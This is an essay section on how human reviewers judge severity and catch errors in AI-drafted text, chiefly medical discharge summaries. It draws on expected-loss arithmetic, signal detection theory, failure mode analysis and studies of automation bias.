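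Professionals sometimes disagree only because one of them missed an error. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professional translators existing error marks to correct, without telling them who had made the marks. For every 100 marks a colleague had made on Chinese–English translations, the translators kept 62, changed 13, deleted 25 and added 59 new ones. When the marks were their own from an earlier round, they still added 30 per 100. This suggests that roughly half of the errors they added to a colleague's work were ones anyone might miss on a first reading.

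However, these figures may understate the real disagreement, because some translators accepted marks too easily. The researchers planted false marks, all labelled as major errors. Translators left 13% of them unchanged in the Chinese–English texts and 25% in the English–German ones, and one translator left 79% unchanged.

### Do they agree on severity?

Graders seem to disagree less about how severe errors are than about which errors are there. In that experiment, translators gave a new severity to at most 13 of every 100 marks. The true number may be lower because that count includes any change to a colleague's mark, whether to its severity, its category or the words it covered. Translators deleted or added marks far more often.

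Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested whether annotators were consistent with themselves by looking for errors that appeared in two translations of the same text. The same annotator marked the same words both times in only 27% of cases for Chinese–English and 45% for English–German. But when they did, they chose the same severity at least about 95% of the time.

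Different people are less consistent with each other. When Almaghout and colleagues counted a match only if both annotators had chosen the same severity, the agreement score fell from 0.51 to 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. A rough calculation from those figures suggests that the annotators disagreed on the severity of between an eighth and a third of the errors they had both marked. In newer data covering 14 language pairs, the same calculation gives between three and five in ten. In both sets, annotators agreed more about major errors than about minor ones, which is mildly reassuring if the main aim is to catch major errors.

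Some graders are also stricter than others. In Freitag and colleagues' study, six translators with nearly equal workloads gave Chinese–English translations average scores from 3.5 to 6.3 points per segment. The strictest may have found more errors, graded them more harshly, or both.

It is similarly unclear why the radiologists in ReXVal disagreed. An average of 1.33 errors across six radiologists is eight errors in total, so they can't all have counted the same number. Yu and colleagues published each radiologist's counts, but, as *ReEvalMed* (2025) points out, the dataset doesn't include the reasons for calling an error significant. If one radiologist counted two significant errors in a report and another counted one, the second may have missed an error or thought it harmless.

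Graders do much better when someone else has already identified the problem and its outcome is known. In *Automating Clavien–Dindo classification with large language models in percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, 21 urologists graded 68 written descriptions of surgical complications on a scale based largely on the treatment each complication required. The typical urologist matched the reference grade exactly 72% of the time, and a statistic that gives partial credit for near misses was 0.94. A reviewer of AI output has to find the errors and grade them before their outcomes are known. The graders in the Stanford pilot disagreed even about an omission they had all seen.

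A firm rule can also produce agreement. In the newer translation data, about 60% of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. Annotators were told to score such translations zero, and their scores agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha above 0.90. For nearly all the other language pairs, alpha was below 0.667, a customary minimum for tentative conclusions, although Almaghout and colleagues doubt that this minimum is realistic for such a subjective task. The high alpha for Egyptian Arabic shows that the annotators followed the rule, but the error may not have been severe, since many Egyptians can read Modern Standard Arabic.

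### Grading the invented discharge summary

The four-level scale from *MedVAL-Bench* suits the invented discharge summary because its levels correspond to what a reviewer should do. The physicians who used it gave each text one overall grade. The table instead lists the grades that a stricter and a more lenient grader might give each flaw.

| Flaw in the draft | Stricter grade | More lenient grade | Reason for any difference |
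|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelt clinic name | 2 | 1 | Whether a letter could go astray |
| Wrong date for a healed ankle sprain | 1 | 1 | None |
| Anticoagulant once daily instead of twice | 4 | 4 | None |
| Penicillin allergy missing | 4 | 3 | Whether other records would show the allergy |
| "Chest pain" instead of "No chest pain" | 4 | 2 | Whether the next doctor would ask the patient before acting |
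| Scan in six months instead of six weeks | 4 | 3 | Whether to assume the worst about what the scan might find |

Both graders give the anticoagulant error the top grade. The patient would take half the intended dose, which could allow a dangerous clot to form, and nobody is likely to question the dose later. Either grader would therefore give the whole summary a 4, whatever they thought of its other flaws.

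The graders disagree about the allergy because they differ on how far to rely on other safeguards. The stricter grader treats the summary as if it were the only record, while the more lenient one expects a pharmacist to notice the error. They might agree that the scan is to check a probably harmless shadow on the lung, but the stricter grader thinks about the patient for whom it is cancer, and the more lenient one thinks about the many patients for whom the delay would make no difference.

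The false chest pain is the hardest to grade. It could lead to unnecessary heart tests, but the next doctor might ask the patient and learn there was no pain. The stricter grade has a precedent in *MedVAL-Bench*. In one example, the source recorded no fluid around the lungs, the AI reported a small amount, and the physician gave the text a 4.

Some of these disagreements matter more than others in practice. Errors at levels 3 and 4 both need an expert's attention, so a reviewer would correct the allergy and the scan whichever grader was right. But the two grades for chest pain fall on either side of the line between optional and required review. If the more lenient grader decided what the physician had to check, the false symptom could stay in the patient's record. More medical knowledge might not make the two graders agree, but they could decide in advance whether to assume that the next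 doctor will ask about the symptom.

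## How should a reviewer weigh likelihood, harm and the cost of checking?

To decide where to look, a reviewer needs to know how likely an error is and how much effort it takes to check, as well as how much harm it could do. A wrong anticoagulant dose, for example, may be dangerous but much rarer than a harmless misspelling of a clinic's name. A physician with three minutes to review a discharge summary has to choose what to check before knowing whether anything is wrong. Decision theory has a standard way to combine these three factors, and the arithmetic for a single check is short.

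### Expected loss

Take any item in a draft, such as a dose or a date, and give it five numbers:

- p is the probability that the item is wrong.
- d is the probability that a check finds the error if there is one.
- L is the loss if the error gets through.
- c is the cost of the check, in the same units as L.
- t is the time the check takes.

If nobody checks the item, the average loss is p × L. If the reviewer does check it, the check costs c, and an error still gets through with probability 1 − d, so the average loss is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check is worth making when the second figure is lower than the first, which simplifies to:

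p × d × L > c

Suppose, using invented figures, that a hospital sets the harm from a misspelt clinic name at 1 and the harm from a wrong anticoagulant dose at 1,000. It values a minute of the physician's time at 0.2 on the same scale. A check of either item would find an existing error nine times out of ten. The clinic name has a 10% chance of being wrong and takes half a minute to check. Checking it would prevent 0.10 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09 units of harm on average and take time valued at 0.10, so skipping the check is slightly better. The dose has only a 1% chance of being wrong and takes two minutes to check. Checking it would prevent 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 9 units of harm on average and take time valued at 0.4, so the physician should check it.

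Reviewers often have more worthwhile checks than time to do them. The usual approach is to rank the checks by the harm they prevent per minute, p × d × L / t. The clinic name scores 0.18 and the dose 4.5. The dose is a tenth as likely to be wrong and takes four times as long to check, but a minute spent checking it prevents 25 times as much harm.

L is the average harm over everything that could happen after the error gets through. This helps when some graders imagine the worst case and others the usual one, because L counts both in proportion to their probability. If a missing penicillin allergy does 50,000 units of harm one time in a hundred and none the rest of the time, L is 500.

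To estimate p, a reviewer can sometimes start from published error rates. In the notes that Asgari and colleagues studied, about one sentence in 155 contained a major fabrication, but that rate is an average over whole notes, most of them written by an old model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, which tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits, suggests that different types of error may cluster in different parts of a summary, which a single value of p for the whole document would hide.

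### Three minutes for one summary

The table applies the rule to the six flaws in the invented discharge summary. The physician doesn't know about the flaws yet, so each row describes a check that might find nothing.

| Item to check against the record | p | d | L | Minutes | Harm prevented | Harm prevented per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 0.02 | 0.9 | 500 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Date of the follow-up scan | 0.02 | 0.9 | 300 | 1 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
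| Anticoagulant dose | 0.01 | 0.9 | 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Chest pain | 0.01 | 0.8 | 50 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clinic name | 0.10 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Date of the old ankle sprain | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

All six checks would take six and a half minutes. The top three would take four minutes and prevent about 98% of the harm that all six would prevent.

With only three minutes, a physician following the ranking would check the allergies and the scan, have too little time left for the dose, and check the chest pain instead, preventing 14.8 units of harm. Checking the allergies and the dose also takes three minutes but prevents 18. Ranking by harm prevented per minute works well when each check is short compared with the time available. With a few long checks and little time, it is better to compare whole combinations of checks.

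The time a check takes also depends on which checks have already been done. Once the physician has opened the record to check the allergies, looking up the dose might take one minute instead of two, which would double that check's score.

### Listing what should be there

The allergy check, the most valuable in the table, is there only because someone thought of allergies before reading the draft. The draft doesn't mention them, so a physician who gave each line a p and an L would miss that check.

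Researchers avoid this problem by working from a reference text. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* counts something as an omission only if it appears in the reference. A reviewer has no reference text, so they have to list what the output should contain. For a discharge summary, the list might include allergies, medication changes, pending test results, and follow-up appointments.

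The list also changes detectability, d. Someone who only rereads the draft might notice a missing allergy one time in fifty, so the check would prevent only 0.2 units of harm. Someone who looks for the allergy line and compares it with the record might notice nine times in ten, which would prevent the 9 units shown in the table. Detectability therefore depends on how the reviewer checks, and a reviewer can often raise it more easily than p or L.

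Even a good list leaves out errors that nobody has thought of. A reviewer who checks only the listed items will find those errors only by luck, so it may help to keep some time for an ordinary read-through.

### How readily to raise an alarm

A check often leaves the reviewer unsure. The physician reads "once daily", vaguely remembers telling the patient to take the tablet morning and evening, and finds the medicine list in the record out of date. Phoning the pharmacy would settle the question but delay the discharge.

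Signal detection theory deals with decisions of this kind. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (2015) gives the example of a person who looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to cycle to work or drive. Driving on a day that stays dry is a false alarm, and cycling into the rain is a miss. The person can't avoid both mistakes completely, but can choose how dark the sky must be before taking the car.

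Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best threshold from the payoffs of the possible outcomes. For a reviewer, the rule is to raise the alarm when:

P(evidence if there is an error) / P(evidence if there is no error) ≥ (1 − p) / p × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss)

The left side measures how strongly the evidence points to an error. On the right, the first fraction is large when errors are rare, so a rare error requires stronger evidence. The second is small when a miss does much more harm than a false alarm, so weaker evidence is enough for a dangerous error. The harm of a miss means how much worse missing the error is than catching it.

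Suppose that 1% of doses are wrong, a needless call to the pharmacy does 20 units of harm, and a missed error does 1,000. The threshold is 99 × 20/1,000, or about 2, so the physician should phone if the evidence is at least twice as likely with a wrong dose as with a right one. Suppose also that a memory like the physician's turns up in 60% of cases where the dose is wrong and in 10% of cases where it is right. The ratio is 6, so the physician should phone, even though the chance that the dose is wrong is only about 6% and roughly 16 out of 17 such calls would be false alarms.

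If a false alarm did the same harm, the threshold for the clinic name would be 9 × 20/1, or 180. The physician should delay the discharge over a spelling only when almost certain it is wrong.

Many people would phone only if they thought the dose was more likely wrong than right. Landy's model can show what that habit would cost. In the model, the strength of the evidence varies from case to case along a bell curve, with one curve for errors and another for correct items. A quantity called d′ ("d prime", unrelated to the d above) is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, so a more discerning reviewer has a higher d′. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who checks 1,000 doses, of which 10 are wrong:

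| When the reviewer phones | Wrong doses caught | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only if the dose is more likely wrong than right | About 1 | Fewer than 1 | About 9,000 |
| According to the rule above | About 7 | About 89 | About 4,300 |

The reviewer is equally discerning in both rows, and only the threshold differs.

Airport baggage screeners face the same conflict between rarity and harm. Bombs are very rare, which favours a high threshold for flagging a bag, but missing one could be catastrophic, which favours a low one. Landy cites evidence that people set such thresholds badly when errors are much rarer than correct items, as they are in most AI drafts.

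The formula also shows why severity alone can't set the threshold. Philosophers have argued that the amount of evidence a scientist demands should depend on the harm a mistake would do. Kaivanto and Steel (2019) reply that nobody can set that amount without also knowing the base rate, which here is p. Someone also has to decide how to balance misses against false alarms, as when a hospital decides how many needless phone calls it would accept to avoid one missed dose. The *Scurich SDT project Final Report* (2022), which applies the theory to aviation security, calls this balance "an inherently subjective value judgment".

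### Failure mode analysis

Safety engineers usually make these judgments in advance, for a whole process. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team maps the steps of the process, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, occurrence and detectability. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement has a simple worksheet for this.

*Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2022) describes the method as medical physicists use it in radiotherapy. A team scores each possible failure from 1 to 10 on occurrence, severity and lack of detectability. An occurrence score of 1 means that the failure happens less than 0.01% of the time, and 10 means more than 5%. Severity runs from no effect to catastrophic. A 10 for lack of detectability means that the failure is very likely to go unnoticed. The team multiplies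 the three scores to get a risk priority number and addresses the failures with the highest numbers first.

The third score works in the opposite direction from d in the expected-loss rule. Failure mode analysis gives higher priority to an error that would probably slip through the process, while the expected-loss rule gives lower priority to a check that would probably miss the error. Both make sense, because the third score concerns how much danger there is and d concerns how much a particular check would reduce it. When an error is dangerous and the available check hardly ever finds it, the team needs a better check.

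Mercolli and colleagues give an invented example in which an AI system marks possible tumours on scans and physicians use its output to choose a treatment. They score an unreliable model 3 for occurrence, 8 for severity and 10 for lack of detectability, which multiply to 240. A hardware failure scores only 5, because it is rare and obvious. They point out that the AI's error can harm the patient only if the physicians also fail to notice it, so better review would lower the score of 240 even if the model stayed the same.

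In *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI*, Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to AI-written discharge summaries at Geneva University Hospitals. A multidisciplinary panel of eight experts listed 14 failure modes from published research and brainstorming, and replaced the usual scales with five-point ones. Reviewers then independently applied the framework to 36 summaries that an open model, GPT-OSS 120B, had written from the real records of four patients.

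The reviewers did this in two rounds and agreed more in the second. By then their agreement was moderate to substantial on which failures were present, and good on the scores for severity and detectability. On average, they rated the framework's usability 79.2 out of 100. The results fit the pattern among translators, who disagree more about which errors are present than about how severe they are. But the 36 summaries cover only four patients, so some of the improvement may have come from growing familiarity with their medical histories. Good agreement also doesn't show that the scores are right, which would have to be tested by comparing them with what happens to patients.

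*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (Nair, Court and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as time-consuming and heavily dependent on expert experience, and tests whether language models can suggest failures that the experts overlooked. No physician could do a full analysis for every draft, but a hospital can do one for each type of document and give its physicians the resulting list.

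### Why multiplying scores can mislead

Mercolli and colleagues' example includes three possible causes of harm to the patient that all score 120. Two of them, human error and poor decision support, have 3 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 4 for lack of detectability. The third, a faulty AI output, has 6, 10 and 2. These scores are ordinal, so they rank failures without measuring the distance between them. A 6 for occurrence means "more often than 3", but not necessarily "twice as often". The equal totals therefore don't show that the faulty output's higher frequency exactly makes up for its being easier to detect.

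The problem is worst at the ends of the scales. Suppose one error could kill a patient and happens once in 10,000 summaries, and another is a harmless misspelling that happens in one out of 20. Both score 5 for difficulty of detection. The potentially fatal error gets 1 × 10 × 5 = 50, and the misspelling gets 10 × 1 × 5 = 50.

If a death counts as 50,000 units of harm and a misspelling as 1, the first error does an average of 5 units of harm per summary and the second 0.05. The method gives both errors the same priority, although the first does 100 times as much harm on average. This happens because the occurrence and severity scores each differ only tenfold, while the second error is 500 times as common as the first and a death is 50,000 times as harmful as a misspelling.

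Ties like this are common because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. Mercolli and colleagues themselves question whether multiplying the scores is meaningful. A team can avoid the worst results by looking at every failure with a top severity score, whatever its product, or by replacing the scores with rough estimates of probability and harm.

### Severity and likelihood in software security

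Software security has more experience than most fields of judging severity and likelihood separately. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into a system. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that researchers recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities between January and mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and found most of them with the help of AI. Attackers exploit only about 1.4%. No organisation can fix every vulnerability at once, so the people who install the fixes have much the same problem as a reviewer with too many drafts.

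They have two main scores. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) grades a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on its characteristics. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) explains that EPSS uses information such as the flaw's age, online mentions and whether attack code is public, but doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do. CVSS is therefore closer to L, and EPSS is closer to p.

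*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), the paper on the third version of EPSS, compared EPSS with CVSS on past data. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of at least 9.1 would have covered 33.5% of the flaws that attackers exploited. Using EPSS to choose about the same number of fixes would have covered 90.4%.

A newer and stricter test gave less impressive results. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores each flaw had 30 days after publication and used each system to select 5% of the flaws. They counted how many of these the US government added to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the following 180 days. They left out flaws already on the list, which removed some of the easiest predictions.

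| Flaws published in | Flaws each system could pick | Later listed as exploited | Caught by CVSS | Caught by EPSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to December 2025 | 1,919 | 40 | 5 | 16 |
| January to March 2026 | 758 | 11 | 4 | 3 |

EPSS did clearly better in 2025, but the two systems together missed 21 of the 40. The early 2026 figures are too small to show which system is better.

The severity score also didn't distinguish between most of the flaws on the list. In 2025, flaws tied at 9.8 filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list, and the researchers chose among them by publication date. A different choice among the tied flaws could have caught anywhere from 3 to 9 of the 40. A physician with twenty lines marked "major" and time to check five has the same difficulty, and may in practice just start at the top of the page. An estimate of which lines are most likely to be wrong would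 be a better tie-breaker.

A low probability of attack doesn't make a flaw safe to ignore, since one successful attack on a hospital could do more harm than many on a club website. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) notes that defenders often combine the two scores with other information. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) moved federal agencies in that direction in June 2026, when it stopped requiring them to rank flaws by CVSS (Infosecurity Magazine, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). CISA (2026) instead lists four factors. Three mainly concern likelihood: whether the system is exposed to the public, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and whether they could automate the attack. The fourth is how much control a successful attacker would gain.

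A flaw that meets all four conditions needs fixing within three days. When CISA analysed one large agency, only 1% of the flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. Those figures show how much work the agency could postpone, but not how many of the postponed flaws attackers will go on to use.

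### What if the numbers are guesses?

An obvious objection to this arithmetic is that nobody knows p or L. The 1% chance of a wrong dose was made up, and no measurement could show that a wrong dose is exactly 1,000 times worse than a misspelt name. Mercolli and colleagues acknowledge that failure mode analysis often lacks reliable data and that its scores can vary widely as a result. Software defenders can estimate probabilities from records of past attacks, but a hospital that has just bought an AI drafting tool has no comparable record of the tool's errors.

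The objection is strongest when two scores are close, and much weaker when they are far apart. In the discharge summary table, the scan scores 5.4 per minute and the dose 4.5, so a slightly different guess would reverse them. But the dose scores 25 times as much as the clinic name, so any one of the figures could be wrong by a factor of ten and the dose would still rank above the clinic name. Two tenfold mistakes in the same direction would reverse the order. A reviewer can test a ranking by calculating each score with low and high values for each number, and treat two checks as tied if their score ranges overlap.

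Estimates to the nearest power of ten are often enough. A team might sort probabilities into one in ten, one in a hundred and one in a thousand, and harms into 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. An error in the dose then has an expected harm of 1/100 × 1,000 = 10, and an error in the clinic name has one of 1/10 × 1 = 0.1. These categories are as coarse as the scores in failure mode analysis, but multiplying them makes sense because they stand for real quantities.

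Working backwards can also help. If a minute of the physician's time is valued at 0.2, the two-minute dose check takes time worth 0.4, so it is worthwhile if L is more than 0.4 / (0.01 × 0.9), or about 44. The physician then only has to decide whether a wrong dose is at least 44 times as bad as a misspelt clinic name, which is far easier than choosing an exact value for L.

A reviewer who refuses to estimate is still making a judgment. Someone who gives every line the same attention assumes that a minute spent checking the ankle sprain does as much good as a minute spent checking the allergies. Writing the numbers down at least lets a colleague dispute them.

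When the estimates are very uncertain, there is a good argument for giving extra weight to harm that can't be undone or is discovered late. Overestimating such a harm wastes some of the hospital physicians' time, but underestimating it may leave a patient permanently harmed. Late discovery also gives the same error time to recur. A misspelt clinic name may cause a letter to be returned within days, and someone can then correct the template. If the AI keeps writing "six months" instead of "six weeks", the first patient may not notice for half a year, and by then the hospital may have sent many others home with the same mistake.

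The extra weight is a choice about how cautious to be, and it is meant to cover harm that the estimate may have missed. It shouldn't count the same harm twice. If L for a stroke already reflects that the damage is permanent, multiplying L again because the damage is irreversible would exaggerate the harm.

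## Do people catch the errors that matter, and why do they miss them?

The calculation for the invented discharge summary was based on a physician finding most errors nine times out of ten when comparing the draft with the patient's record. Real professionals given flawed AI output have often done much worse.

### Flawed output in front of professionals

Biro and colleagues (2025) showed 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore–Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending". Four of the replies contained errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a medicine's name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, and one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's illness to a stomach bug, although the symptoms were textbook signs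 of diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal if not treated quickly.

Each of these drafts got past at least 13 of the 20 physicians. The average physician missed two-thirds of them, and only one physician corrected all four, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians called the drafts trustworthy and 75% called them safe to use.

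At least 13 physicians missed each error, but only seven to nine sent each flawed draft exactly as the AI had written it. So at least four physicians per draft must have changed something else and left the error in place.

All 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have missed the child's diabetic emergency if they had written the reply themselves.

For an older paper, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 suggestions, 12 were wrong.

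| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that the very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, did better than the other groups when the AI suggested the wrong category. They still gave the wrong category more often than the right one in these cases.

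A team at the University of Nottingham made the comparison that both experiments lacked by having ten readers interpret mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The test set included 14 cases of cancer that the tool failed to mark. The median reader found 71% of these cancers without the tool and 39% with it.

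Eye tracking showed that the readers also looked at those images slightly less intently when they had the tool, making 0.44 fixations per second instead of 0.47. On these images, the tool had left the site of the cancer unmarked, an error of omission like that of a draft summary that leaves out an allergy.

### Checking and trust in everyday use

People in an experiment know they are being watched. Anthropic's AI Fluency Index (2026) looked at ordinary use instead. It used AI models to check 9,830 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in January 2026 for 11 behaviours from Dakan and Feller's framework, including three that belong to discernment.

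About one conversation in eight produced an artefact, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. In these conversations, people gave fuller instructions and were, for example, 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask the model to explain its reasoning (3.1 points).

This is only a correlation, and Anthropic offers several explanations. People may check less because the work looks finished. They may be doing tasks where facts matter less, such as designing a web page, or they may check the work outside the conversation, for instance by running the code. The index counts signs of checking in the conversation, so it can't show whether anyone missed an error.

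People become more cautious after seeing an AI fail. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, had 577 US adults watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. The tool failed one, three or five times, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams, depending on the group. Participants then bid real money for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each successful diagram.

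The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate participants had just seen, each attempt would have been worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Bids fell by 6 cents while the expected reward fell by 20. The comparison is rough, because participants had to write their own prompts and may have doubted their own ability as well as the tool's.

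The researchers had also expected failures on simple diagrams to reduce people's trust more than failures on complex ones. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The difficulty of a diagram is not the same as the severity of an error, but in this experiment people's trust depended more on how many errors they had seen than on what kind.

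The researchers told those participants about every failure. A physician who overlooks a wrong dose may never hear about it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when people aren't told about failures. People answered hard two-choice questions about subjects such as physics and probability, discussed five of them with an AI assistant, and then answered those five again. The assistant was instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never.

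When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently helpful assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the helpful assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%, so they had not learned which kind of assistant they had.

The questions were deliberately difficult. In a preliminary test, people got 47% of them right, about the same as guessing. A physician knows far more about medicine than these participants knew about the questions, and would recognise some bad advice without feedback. But the result suggests that "I've used it for months without problems" is weak evidence of safety if nobody has checked for missed errors.

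### Wrong words that fit their context

Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons for the misses, including trust in the AI, fatigue, and failure to consider other diagnoses once the AI's answer seemed plausible. Their experiment couldn't separate these causes, but psychologists have studied some of them individually.

One reason people miss errors applies to any text, including AI output. In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this mistake the Moses illusion. People rarely make it if the question names Nixon instead. The usual explanation is that readers check only loosely whether a word fits its context, and Moses, another Old Testament figure, fits well enough.

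"Once daily" fits a medicine list in the same way, and a stomach bug fits a message about a sick child. Language models are trained to produce words that are likely in context, so their errors may often fit the context too. A typist's slip is more likely to look odd, as in "once dialy".

An experiment with AI suggestions shows that catching an error depends a lot on what the reviewer must do to see it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and the worker had to judge whether the figure was correct. (Scopes are categories of emissions, and Scope 3 covers indirect ones such as business travel.) The researchers had written the statements themselves and planted errors in some.

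| What was wrong with the figure | Share of workers who caught it |
|---|---|
| Digits mixed up | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or scope | About 77% |
| Broke the rules for which figures count | 31% |

The statements all had the same form, so workers couldn't spot errors from the wording. They could find the first two kinds of error by matching the figure against the table. To find the third, they had to understand rules, such as one requiring a figure to cover the whole company. The rules were on every screen, but most workers still missed the error. Only four of the seven scored tables contained errors, so each rate is based on very few examples, and one confusing table could have lowered the last rate considerably.

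Likewise, if the record behind the invented discharge summary were out of date, only someone who knew the patient's correct anticoagulant dose could catch a wrong one.

### Confident wording

A model's tone can also affect what readers notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had several language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with hidden instructions to write in either an authoritative or a cautious, uncertain tone. Crowdworkers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

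| Instructed style | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in the authoritative answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones. The crowdworkers instead flagged errors more often in the cautious answers. Their rate was more than half the researchers' rate for cautious answers, but less than a tenth of it for authoritative ones.

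Some of the real difference in errors probably came from length, because the cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims. The researchers' count is also an imperfect standard, since they knew what they were testing, and the models are now old. But the gap between the two counts grew so much with assertiveness that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

Another part of the experiment suggests that people's overall impression of an answer can influence how they judge its individual facts. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. These irrelevant answers should have contained no more false statements than the others, but crowdworkers marked them as factually wrong more often. A fluent, well-organised draft may likewise make people trust its facts too much.

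A reviewer who relied on tone would trust too many of the flat statements common in clinical notes and contracts. Tone doesn't indicate severity either, since two errors in Asgari and colleagues' notes were worded with equal caution but one was more serious than the other.

### Rare errors and second errors

People are worse at finding things that rarely appear. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search cluttered images for tools, as a stand-in for baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Researchers call this the prevalence effect. Someone who almost never finds anything may stop searching sooner, or need stronger evidence before reporting something.

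Serious errors in AI drafts are rare, and probably rarer in practice than in most experiments. Biro and colleagues put errors in 4 of their 18 drafts, and Dratsch and colleagues in 12 of their last 40 suggestions, but in the Stanford pilot physicians rated only one of 100 discharge summaries as likely to cause moderate harm. If the prevalence effect carries over to drafts, physicians in a real clinic could miss a larger share of serious errors than those in Biro's experiment did. Better models would make errors even rarer, and so perhaps harder to catch, but the errors would still do less harm in total unless the miss rate rose faster than the error rate fell.

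There is less evidence from AI output. Beck and colleagues made the first three of ten suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how many errors people caught in the other seven. But ten tables may be too few for habits to form, and everyone was shown errors in the later tables.

Finding one error can also make people less likely to find another. In 1990, Berbaum and colleagues tested this by adding simulated lung nodules to chest X-rays that already showed another abnormality. Radiologists found fewer of the original abnormalities when a nodule had been added. Researchers call this effect satisfaction of search, because the first discovery seems to satisfy the searcher.

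A physician reviewing the invented discharge summary might correct the misspelt clinic name, feel that they have checked the draft properly, and sign it. Minor errors would then do more damage than their severity grades suggest, because each one could distract from something worse. Biro's results fit this idea, since several physicians edited each flawed draft but left the error in. The results don't test it, though, because the physicians may have been adjusting the tone, and each flawed draft contained only one of the four errors, so correcting one error couldn't have distracted them from another.

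### Effort, pay and time pressure

Reporting an error usually creates work. Beck and colleagues measured the effect by requiring some workers to enter the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply a correction marked fewer figures as wrong, missing more errors but raising fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the workers' age, sex and other characteristics.

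In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have made people require more evidence before raising an alarm, without making them worse at telling when one was needed. This didn't reduce accuracy, which counts a miss and a false alarm equally. But it could be harmful in a hospital, where a missed dose is far worse than an unnecessary phone call.

The most serious errors may also take the most work to correct. A physician can fix a misspelt medicine in a second, but correcting the reply about the child would have meant writing a new one and perhaps telephoning the parents. That extra work gives physicians a reason to let serious errors pass, though there is no evidence that Biro's physicians noticed the problem and did so. Beck and colleagues suggest having some people look for errors and others correct them.

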